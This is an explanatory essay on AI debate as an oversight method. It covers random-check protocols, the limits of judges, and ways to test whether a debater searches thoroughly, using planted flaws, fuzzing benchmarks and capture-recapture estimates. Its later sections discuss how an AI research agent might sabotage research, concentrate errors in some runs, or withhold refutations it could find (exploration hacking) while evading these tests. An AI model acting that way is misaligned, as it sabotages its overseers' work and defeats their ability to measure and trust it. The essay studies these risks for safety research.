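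Training debaters to play this game may be difficult. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt with reinforcement learning, which used Llama models with one to eight billion parameters and questions about long passages of text. Bob's estimates didn't reliably improve, and in the main experiment Alice's behaviour hardly changed. Her sub-claims sometimes had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute these results to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach, and argue that the small size of the models isn't the only problem. The experiment is only weak evidence about how the method would work with strong debaters, because the models are far weaker than current ones and the experiment didn't include deliberately hidden flaws.

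### Making random checks good enough

A newer protocol lets Bob check sub-claims at random, but bans arguments for which random checks would be hopeless. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate it with a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a topic are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that two-thirds of them, or 66, do so. If her overall claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. In general, a false claim of a two-thirds majority must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks a random paper from Alice's two-thirds, the chance that he catches a lie is therefore at least

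(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

He doesn't need any idea which papers are bad, and ten random checks will catch at least one lie about 95% of the time.

Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. If she is wrong about even one, she no longer has a majority. A single random check might have only a one in 50 chance of catching the lie, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. But under the protocol's rules he doesn't have to check any, because Alice loses as soon as he shows that a single mistake could overturn the conclusion.

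To apply this rule, the debaters need to measure how easily mistakes could overturn a conclusion. They give each sub-claim a non-negative weight, so that the weights in every set of mistakes that would overturn the conclusion add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is the argument's sensitivity, ρ, known technically as fractional block sensitivity. With 66 of 99 papers, every such set includes at least 17 of the 66, so giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 is enough, and ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. With 50 of 99 papers, ρ is 50. If a conclusion needs all of its q sub-claims to be true, ρ is q.

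Bob uses the same weights to decide what to check, picking each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If the conclusion is false, Alice's mistakes have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ. The weights needn't be equal. If the claim about the 99 papers also depended on one assumption about how to count them, that assumption would get a weight of 1, ρ would rise to about 5, and Bob would check the assumption about a fifth of the time.

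The sub-claim that Bob picks may still be too complicated for the judge. In that case Alice divides it in the same way, with the same limit on ρ, and Bob picks again. After d levels they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to decide. If Alice's original claim was false, there is a chance of at least 1/ρ at each level that Bob picks another false claim. The chance that the judge ends up with a false claim is therefore at least

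(1/ρ)ᵈ = ρ⁻ᵈ.

With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, the chance that a single debate catches a lie is one in 4⁵, or one in 1,024. If each level instead had 99 sub-claims that all needed to be true, the chance could be as low as one in 99⁵, or about one in 9.5 billion. At one minute per debate, 1,024 debates would take the judge about 17 hours, and 9.5 billion would take about 18,000 years. Even with a sensitivity of 4, a single debate is very weak evidence, and catching a lie with 95% probability would take about 3,070 debates.

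This guarantee holds whatever Alice does, so it addresses the problem of selection well. Alice can choose which sub-claims to lie about, but she can't choose ones that Bob tends to overlook, because he picks at random. The guarantee is also stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it applies to every question, not just on average, and each debater's best strategy is to be honest whatever the other does.

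Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better with only black-box access to the judge, meaning that it can learn the judge's verdict on a claim only by asking. Suppose the sensitivity is at least ρ at every level and the simple claims at the bottom are all different. Then reaching the right conclusion 95% of the time takes at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions to the judge, or 922 when ρ is 4 and there are five levels. This is true even if Bob is honest, sees the whole argument, and chooses each question in light of the earlier answers. However he spreads his questions, some set of claims would overturn the conclusion if they were false, and he is unlikely to ask about them.

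The protocol restricts the arguments Alice may use instead of making Bob a better searcher. With that restriction, even a random search is good enough. Developers do something similar when they design software to be testable.

### Does the opponent still need skill?

Bob no longer has to know which sub-claim is false, but someone still has to check that the sub-claims establish the conclusion. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on a simple rule for combining the sub-claims, such as a majority vote, and that the judge can easily tell whether a proposed division is valid.

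For example, the steps in the argument about the town's reserve are all true, but together they count the same money twice. If the judge accepted the division into steps, Bob could check steps at random forever and never find a false one. In Barnes and Christiano's debates, the opponent could also dispute whether the sub-claims supported the conclusion. That would allow Bob to object to the double counting, but only if he were skilled enough to notice it.

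Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that a judge can verify a single AI's work with spot checks, without an opponent, provided the result would stay the same if a small fraction of the judgements behind it were wrong. If the result can withstand errors in 1% of the judgements, one version of their method needs on the order of a hundred checks, however many judgements the computation uses. But if the result depends on every judgement being right, the judge may have to check them all. Their method also requires everyone to agree on the whole computation in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice divide up her claims as the debate proceeds.

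Skill is therefore most valuable for arguments that are too sensitive for random checks. The lower bound doesn't rule this out, because it assumes Bob learns about individual claims only by asking the judge. A real debater who knows some physics can often tell which step looks doubtful. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

### What the judge has to get right

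The protocol treats the judge's verdicts as the truth. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1% of simple false claims. Alice can still try to select flaws that will be missed, by building her argument out of those claims. If she succeeds, Bob's random checks will keep leading to claims that the judge accepts.

Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would help with careless mistakes, but not with a bias that most people share. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post gave the example of judges finding claims more believable when they sound positive. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue. Buhl and colleagues treat good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

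### True claims that the rules exclude

The protocol moves some of the difficulty from Bob, who no longer has to find the flaw, to an honest Alice, who has to find an argument with low sensitivity and answer every sub-claim in it correctly. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that such arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the truth, but they don't know how often that is the case. A judge may also find it hard to tell whether evidence is independent, since ten papers that agree may all have used the same data.

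Some true claims will lose because Alice has no such argument. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers do support a claim, an honest Alice who says so will lose. Mathematical proofs are a more serious case, since a proof usually fails if any step is wrong. Barnes pointed out that the stability condition rules out proofs and any other argument in which errors can accumulate. Rejecting these arguments is safe in that it doesn't make the judge accept anything false. But, as with failed proofs, the judge shouldn't conclude that the rejected claims are false.

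Claims about software security are often very sensitive too. A single bad input refutes the claim that a video decoder never writes to memory it shouldn't touch. If Alice defended the claim by arguing that each of the decoder's 10,000 functions is safe, the sensitivity would be 10,000.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and save debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This seems sensible because a proof checker can check every step instead of sampling them. The decoder claim is precise enough to prove this way, but a claim such as "nothing in this research plan is dangerous" may not be. Alice could make such a claim less sensitive by weakening it. If she argued that all 10,000 functions were safe but concluded only that at least 95% were, the sensitivity would fall to about 20. The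 weaker claim may not be enough, though, because an attacker may need only one unsafe function.

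## Testing whether a debater's search is good enough

Random checks work only for arguments that still hold if they contain a few mistakes. For other arguments, the judge depends on the debater's skill at finding flaws, so developers need a way to test that skill. Buhl and colleagues describe where such a test would fit in the wider argument that a system trained by debate is safe.

They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their setting is an AI agent that does research for an AI company. The agent works for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and then sends back something like a research paper. The danger they examine most closely is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The safety case rests on four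 claims:

1. Debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the company uses the agent, because training continues on its real work.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The debater's search matters most for the claim about equilibrium.

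### Why a flat reward curve isn't enough

At a global equilibrium, neither debater could raise its average reward by switching to any other policy (way of choosing its statements). An approximate equilibrium allows for small gains. A local equilibrium is weaker because it only rules out gains from policies close to the current one. A debater criticising the argument about the town's reserve could be at a local equilibrium even if it never considers two disasters in one year. An incomplete refutation gets no reward, so the debater's reward curve would stay flat.

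Buhl and colleagues would accept diminishing returns from training and reasonable-looking outputs as evidence of a local equilibrium. They have much less evidence that the equilibrium would also be global. Computers can efficiently solve similar games when they can list every strategy in a table, but nobody can do that for debates in ordinary language.

They need an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't forgoing high reward available from moves it hasn't tried. They say they don't know how to get a robust one. They also assume that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching a global equilibrium, an assumption they call "mostly a hunch", and they accept that training might simply get stuck. An exploration guarantee would help with either problem because it concerns how much reward the model is missing, not why, so developers wouldn't have to define scheming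 or look for it.

### Six proposals and their counterparts in testing

Buhl and colleagues offer six early ideas for getting an exploration guarantee. Two involve interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. Each idea resembles something software testers already do, and their experience suggests where it might fail.

| Proposal for debate | Nearest counterpart in testing | What the counterpart can miss |
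|---|---|---|
| Train a model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring | Extrapolating a fuzzer's coverage rate | Bugs too rare to have affected the data so far |
| Take the best of many answers from a trusted model, to see how well the debater ought to do | Running a second, simpler fuzzer for comparison | Bugs that neither fuzzer can trigger |
| Train one debater further against a fixed opponent | Fuzzing one version of a program for longer | Bugs that the fuzzer's search distribution excludes |
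| Use interpretability to predict whether training levelled off at an equilibrium or because exploration failed | Analysing source code without running it | Faults outside the tool's rules or model of the program |
| Search the model's weights for signs that some extra training data would sharply change its reward | Giving a stuck fuzzer new sample inputs | Bugs unlike anything the new samples lead to |
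| Study models that researchers have trained to hold back, and test ways of forcing them to explore | Planting bugs and counting how many a fuzzer finds | Natural bugs that differ from the planted ones |

The comparison with a trusted model is probably the easiest to try. Developers could ask an older model they trust for 1,000 objections to each argument and keep the one the judge likes best. If the older model wins 30% of debates this way and the newly trained debater wins 10%, the new debater is missing reward it could probably get. But if the older model wins only 8%, developers learn almost nothing about objections the older model can't find, which are the ones they wanted a stronger debater for.

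A gap between the two models might also have an innocent explanation. If the judge falls for invented quotations, the best of 1,000 objections may contain one, and an honest debater that refuses to invent them will seem to be passing up reward. Buhl and colleagues make the related point that exploration guarantees are much more useful when developers are confident in the reward.

Further training against a fixed opponent can also miss an objection that Bob deliberately avoids. If Bob trains for longer while Alice stays the same, and her reward doesn't fall much, Buhl and colleagues would count this as evidence that Alice was not exploration hacking. But Bob could keep avoiding the objection through the extra training, and Alice's reward would stay just as high. An opponent built from a different model would make this a better test.

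### Planting flaws

A more direct approach is to insert errors into sound arguments and count how many the debater finds. If it finds 40 out of 50, its success rate on errors of that kind is probably between 67% and 89%. The range would be much wider with only seven inserted errors, as in the earlier comparison of random testing with proof.

The history of fuzzing shows why "of that kind" is an important limit. In 2016, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues introduced LAVA, a tool that automatically plants thousands of bugs in a program. It runs the program on a sample file and looks for bytes that the program has read but hardly used. It then adds code that misuses memory if four of those bytes have a particular value, so blind guessing is as hopeless as it was with the four-byte magic number. But the trick of copying the value from the program's comparison into the file triggers nearly all of these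 bugs. In 2019, a fuzzer called Redqueen used a version of this trick on LAVA's standard test set and found more bugs than the set's makers had listed. That is a real achievement, but it is little evidence that Redqueen would find bugs like the one in OpenBSD, which depended on a missing check and on numbers wrapping round.

Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer therefore built Magma, a benchmark that puts real bugs back into current software. It began with 118 bugs in seven programs. Magma records separately whether a fuzzer reached each bug and whether it triggered it, so testers can tell which step of the search failed. The bugs are more realistic than LAVA's, but someone has already found all of them, which isn't true of natural bugs in general.

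Planted flaws in arguments could be too easy to find for similar reasons. If someone plants an error by changing one step of a correct solution, that step may contradict the steps around it, whereas the steps after a natural error often build on it. Natural errors have also survived their author's own checks. And if one language model inserts all the errors, they may share a style that another model can learn to spot. But a skilled person can plant an error that is much harder to find than most accidental ones. Developers can check whether planted flaws are easier to find by testing the same debater on both kinds.

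*Learning to Disprove* (2026) illustrates the problem of sameness with *Learning to Disprove* (2026)'s method of producing false mathematical claims.

 

The method drops a condition from a true theorem. For example, "every prime above 2 is odd" is true, but "every prime is odd" is false, and the counterexample is 2. Any counterexample to the shortened claim must violate the missing condition, because the original theorem covers every other case. A model trained on many such claims could learn to look for the missing condition, which won't help with claims that are false for some other reason.

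### What models found in flawed solutions

For arguments outside programming, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five datasets of long solutions in which experts had marked the errors. They obtained the errors in different ways:

- For 95 questions in mathematics, science and related fields, a model corrupted a correct solution, and the researchers reviewed and revised the result.
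- For 191 graduate-level science questions, experts reviewed false solutions drafted by a model, and rewrote most of them so that the errors would fool a non-expert.
- For 319 medical questions, the errors arose naturally in a model's own answers. Four-fifths of the questions were ones the model had got wrong.
- For 452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, at least two people with relevant expertise checked every sentence.
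- For 648 programming problems, half had correct solutions and half had solutions into which a model had inserted a bug.

Recchia and colleagues tested whether models could tell if a solution was flawed and whether they could identify the same error as the expert. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as the best models at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at identifying the error. In a debate, a model like that would detect that its opponent was wrong but be unable to tell the judge why, like an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument.

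Human programmers had the same difficulty when they assessed arguments about whether a piece of code was correct. They judged 92% of the arguments correctly but matched the reference description of the error only 60% of the time. The match rate was 26% for arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. These figures are rough, because a language model did the marking and some mismatches may be disagreements about how to describe an error. Still, developers who score a debater only on its verdicts could greatly overestimate how many refutations it can give.

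Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, asked for counterexamples that a computer could check, which avoided the problem of marking descriptions. Their benchmark, REFUTE, contains 324 incorrect programs that people had submitted to online programming contests. The model receives the problem and the faulty program, and writes code that produces an input. It succeeds if the input obeys the problem's rules and the faulty program gives a different output from a correct one.

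The flaws in REFUTE are natural, but the selection made them harder than average to find. Sinha and colleagues preferred programs that had passed all the official tests before another contestant broke them. They excluded 58 programs that random inputs could break within a minute. They also excluded 21 whose authors had deliberately added code that gave a wrong answer only when one unlikely number appeared in the input. Sinha and colleagues suspect that those authors wanted to bait rivals, who earn points for breaking a submission.

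The best model tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, found counterexamples for about 9% of the faulty programs, though its contest rating implied that it could solve about 48% of the problems from scratch. Showing it a correct solution hardly helped, and neither did letting it run code up to ten times. So a model may be able to solve a problem without being able to show what is wrong with someone else's solution, which counts against the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The comparison is a little unfair, however, because the 48% is an estimate and the errors in the programs were unusually subtle.

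These scores date from February 2025 and aren't a reliable guide to current models. By the time of *FindTheFlaws*, the best models already matched or beat the human baselines on several of its datasets, though clearly not on Lojban. Newer models have also improved greatly on Anthropic's 21 old logic bugs. The gap between knowing that something is wrong and showing it will probably last longer than any score, and developers should measure both abilities for each new debater.

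Tests should also report how many tries a debater had. *CodeHacker* (2026), which describes an AI agent that tries to break programming contest submissions, counts a success if any of a fixed number of inputs breaks the submission. A judge who will hear only one objection needs the success rate for a single try, unless the debater can tell privately which of its objections is right.

### Estimating the total from two searchers

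Planted flaws can also help estimate how many natural flaws a debater has missed. If a debater finds 40 of 50 planted flaws and 12 natural ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, then it has found about 80% of the natural flaws and missed about three. But if natural flaws are harder to find and it has found only 30% of them, it has missed about 28.

A second searcher can take the place of the planted flaws. Ecologists call this capture-recapture, and use it to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. For flaws, let a be the number that one debater finds, b the number that another finds, and m the number that both find. If there are N flaws in total, the second debater has found b/N of them. If it is equally good at finding the ones that the first debater found, then it has found the same share of those,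 so

m/a = b/N, which gives N = ab/m.

If one debater finds 30 flaws, the other finds 20, and 12 of these are the same, N is 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50. The debaters have found 38 different flaws between them, so about 12 remain unfound.

This estimate is too low if the debaters have the same blind spots. If the argument contains another 50 flaws that neither debater can see, then a, b and m don't change, and the estimate is still 50 when the true number is 100. The estimate is also too low if both debaters can find the hard flaws but rarely do. Suppose there are 100 flaws, half easy and half hard, and each debater independently finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 45, and they share about 32, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives about 62. The search looks almost complete because both debaters find many of the same easy flaws.

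The estimate is instead too high when the debaters have complementary strengths. If one debater finds 80% of the first half and 10% of the second, and the other does the reverse, each still finds 45, but they have only eight in common. The estimate is then about 253.

### How much a fuzzer and a language model overlap

Groß compared Google's two systems for finding bugs in the JavaScript engine V8, a fuzzer called Fuzzilli and a language-model system called BigSleep, on code added between April and September 2026. Which system found more depends on what is counted. BigSleep filed more reports (441 against 316), but Fuzzilli had more reports marked as vulnerabilities (178 against 95). Many of those were duplicates or needed no action, so the totals given earlier, 45 for BigSleep and 37 for Fuzzilli, count only vulnerabilities that had led to a fix.

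Groß found a 25% overlap in the specific bugs that the two systems reported. That could be a share of all the different vulnerabilities or of one system's findings, and the formula gives very different results for each. Groß also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and found an overlap of roughly 60%. The table applies each figure to the counts of 37 and 45. The last row is only an illustration, since the 60% comes from a different set of bugs.

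| Meaning of the overlap | Found by both | Different vulnerabilities found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of all different vulnerabilities | 16 | 66 | 104 |
| 25% of Fuzzilli's 37 | 9 | 73 | 185 |
| 60% of all different vulnerabilities | 31 | 51 | 54 |

The same two counts are therefore compatible with having found nearly everything or less than half.

Groß warns that the 25% tends to be too low, probably because the systems search the same live code. Once a developer fixes a bug that one system reported, the other can no longer find it. Fuzzilli usually picks up new code within hours, whereas BigSleep runs once a day. In debate, developers can avoid this problem by giving each debater the original argument and keeping their critiques separate.

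Even at 60%, many vulnerabilities could be found by only one system, and Groß recommends using both. Language models may also differ a lot from one another. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports a test by the company Echo in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai examined the same three open-source projects. Of the 121 potential issues left after Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three.

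If the three models found equal numbers, each found about 48 and each pair shared about eight, which suggests a total of nearly 300. I don't put much weight on that estimate.

 

Most false alarms that slipped through would be reported by only one model, and each would raise the estimate. Two runs of the same model might also, by chance, find mostly different issues, in which case the low overlap would suggest short searches more than different blind spots. Repeated runs of each model would make Echo's comparison more informative.

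### What trained debaters have shown

The evidence so far covers models that search for flaws when asked. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic by debate, and their results give some idea of how its search develops.

The solver's accuracy stopped rising about 40% of the way through training. Its peak of 74.7% was below the 77.3% that the same model reached when trained on the true answers, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why debate levelled off early. To see whether the debaters were still learning, they matched each one against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The critic seemed to improve for about the first quarter of training and the solver for about the first 40%. After that the results were fairly stable, with no clear sign of the cycles Irving and colleagues had worried about.

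This is reasonable evidence of a local equilibrium but weak evidence of a global one, because versions of the critic from nearby points in training probably fail to find the same objections. Similarly, a fuzzer's plateau looks much the same whether the fuzzer has found all the bugs or can't get past a checksum.

In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the solver's solutions fixed and trained the critic with the true answers. When asked only to judge whether a solution was correct, the critic learned to do so accurately, so debate training had not brought out all of its ability. It improved only slowly when its task was to convince the judge of the true verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too stubborn or its feedback too noisy. If so, recognition is a large part of the problem, though the critic may also have known that an answer was wrong without knowing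 where the mistake was.

The critic's tactics are a reason not to treat its win rate as a measure of how well it finds flaws. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of the question, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones. With a weaker judge, it often bluffed by inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Kenton and colleagues measured whether final answers were right, not what share of the solver's flaws the critic found. They could measure that share by planting errors in the solver's solutions at intervals during training and checking whether the critic named them.

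Dishonest debaters can also search too little, which makes debate look safer than it is. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people debated questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But the researchers caution that their human debaters may have missed winning dishonest strategies. An AI system that trains on millions of debates might find them. So when honesty does well in a test, developers need evidence that the dishonest debater searched as thoroughly as the honest one.

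### Average errors and worst cases

Tests like these can support a claim about a debater's average error rate. By the 3/n rule, if a debater finds the flaw in 3,000 false arguments without a miss, developers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 false arguments from the same source. That may be enough where a single error does little harm, because developers can correct mistakes as they find them and keep training the model on new cases.

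Buhl and colleagues rely on this in their safety case. They assume that sabotaging a research project takes some minimum number of bad actions, and that the agent's error rate is too low for it to take that many before the company resets the datacentre. For example, if sabotage requires 20 bad actions and an agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an average error rate of 0.5%, it will make an average of five errors per run. If the errors are independent, it will make at least 20 in about one run in three million.

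But an agent that wanted to sabotage research would concentrate its errors in some runs. It could make no errors in three runs out of four and 20 in the other, and its average would still be five. If developers know only the average, they can't rule out sabotage in a quarter of all runs. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible, and include the resets to stop the agent from coordinating across runs. Their calculation still requires a limit on errors within each run, which an average over many runs doesn't provide.

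Where a single error could be disastrous, developers would need an impractical number of tests. To be 95% sure that the chance of any failure in a million decisions is below 5%, they would need about 60 million tests without a failure. The real decisions would also have to resemble the tests, and a dishonest debater can choose arguments unlike those tested. Buhl and colleagues accept that their safety case fails in such high-stakes settings. They hope to extend it by having debaters check several candidate actions before the agent takes one, and by finding ways to draw out a model's bad behaviour before release. They are far from confident that this will work.

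### When the debater withholds what it knows

Deliberate withholding undermines even the claim about average errors. Suppose two debaters each produce 200 critiques of a false argument without refuting it, one because it can't find the refutation and the other because it finds it every time but withholds it. If their critiques are alike, a Good-Turing estimate, the 3/n rule and any other statistic computed from the critiques will be the same for both. Even two million critiques would not help, because the developers want to know whether a debater can find the refutation, and the statistics only measure how it behaves under test.

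Capture-recapture has the same weakness. If two copies of a model withhold the same objections, the estimated total will be too low.

Planted flaws make a better test because developers know a refutation exists and can see when the debater fails to give it. A poor score could still mean either that the debater can't find the flaws or that it is withholding them. A good score is reassuring only if the debater can't tell the tests from real debates. If planted flaws have a recognisable style, a debater could report all of them and stay silent about some natural flaws. Developers could make planted flaws harder to recognise by having several people and models write them and by mixing them into real debates.

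Other evidence must come from outside the debater's own choices. If a weaker model that developers trust keeps finding refutations that a stronger debater misses, the stronger one may well be holding back. Developers could also train the debater briefly on flaws with known answers. Jang and colleagues' definition of exploration hacking requires a latent ability that a small change to the model's weights might reveal, so a sudden jump in success on other kinds of flaw would suggest that the debater already had the skill. The absence of a jump would be weak evidence against this, since the debater might resist this training too, and a weaker model can't reveal that the debater is withholding objections the weaker model couldn't find itself. Partly for this reason, methods that examine the model's internal computations seem necessary, and Buhl and colleagues strongly expect exploration guarantees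 to depend on new methods of this kind.
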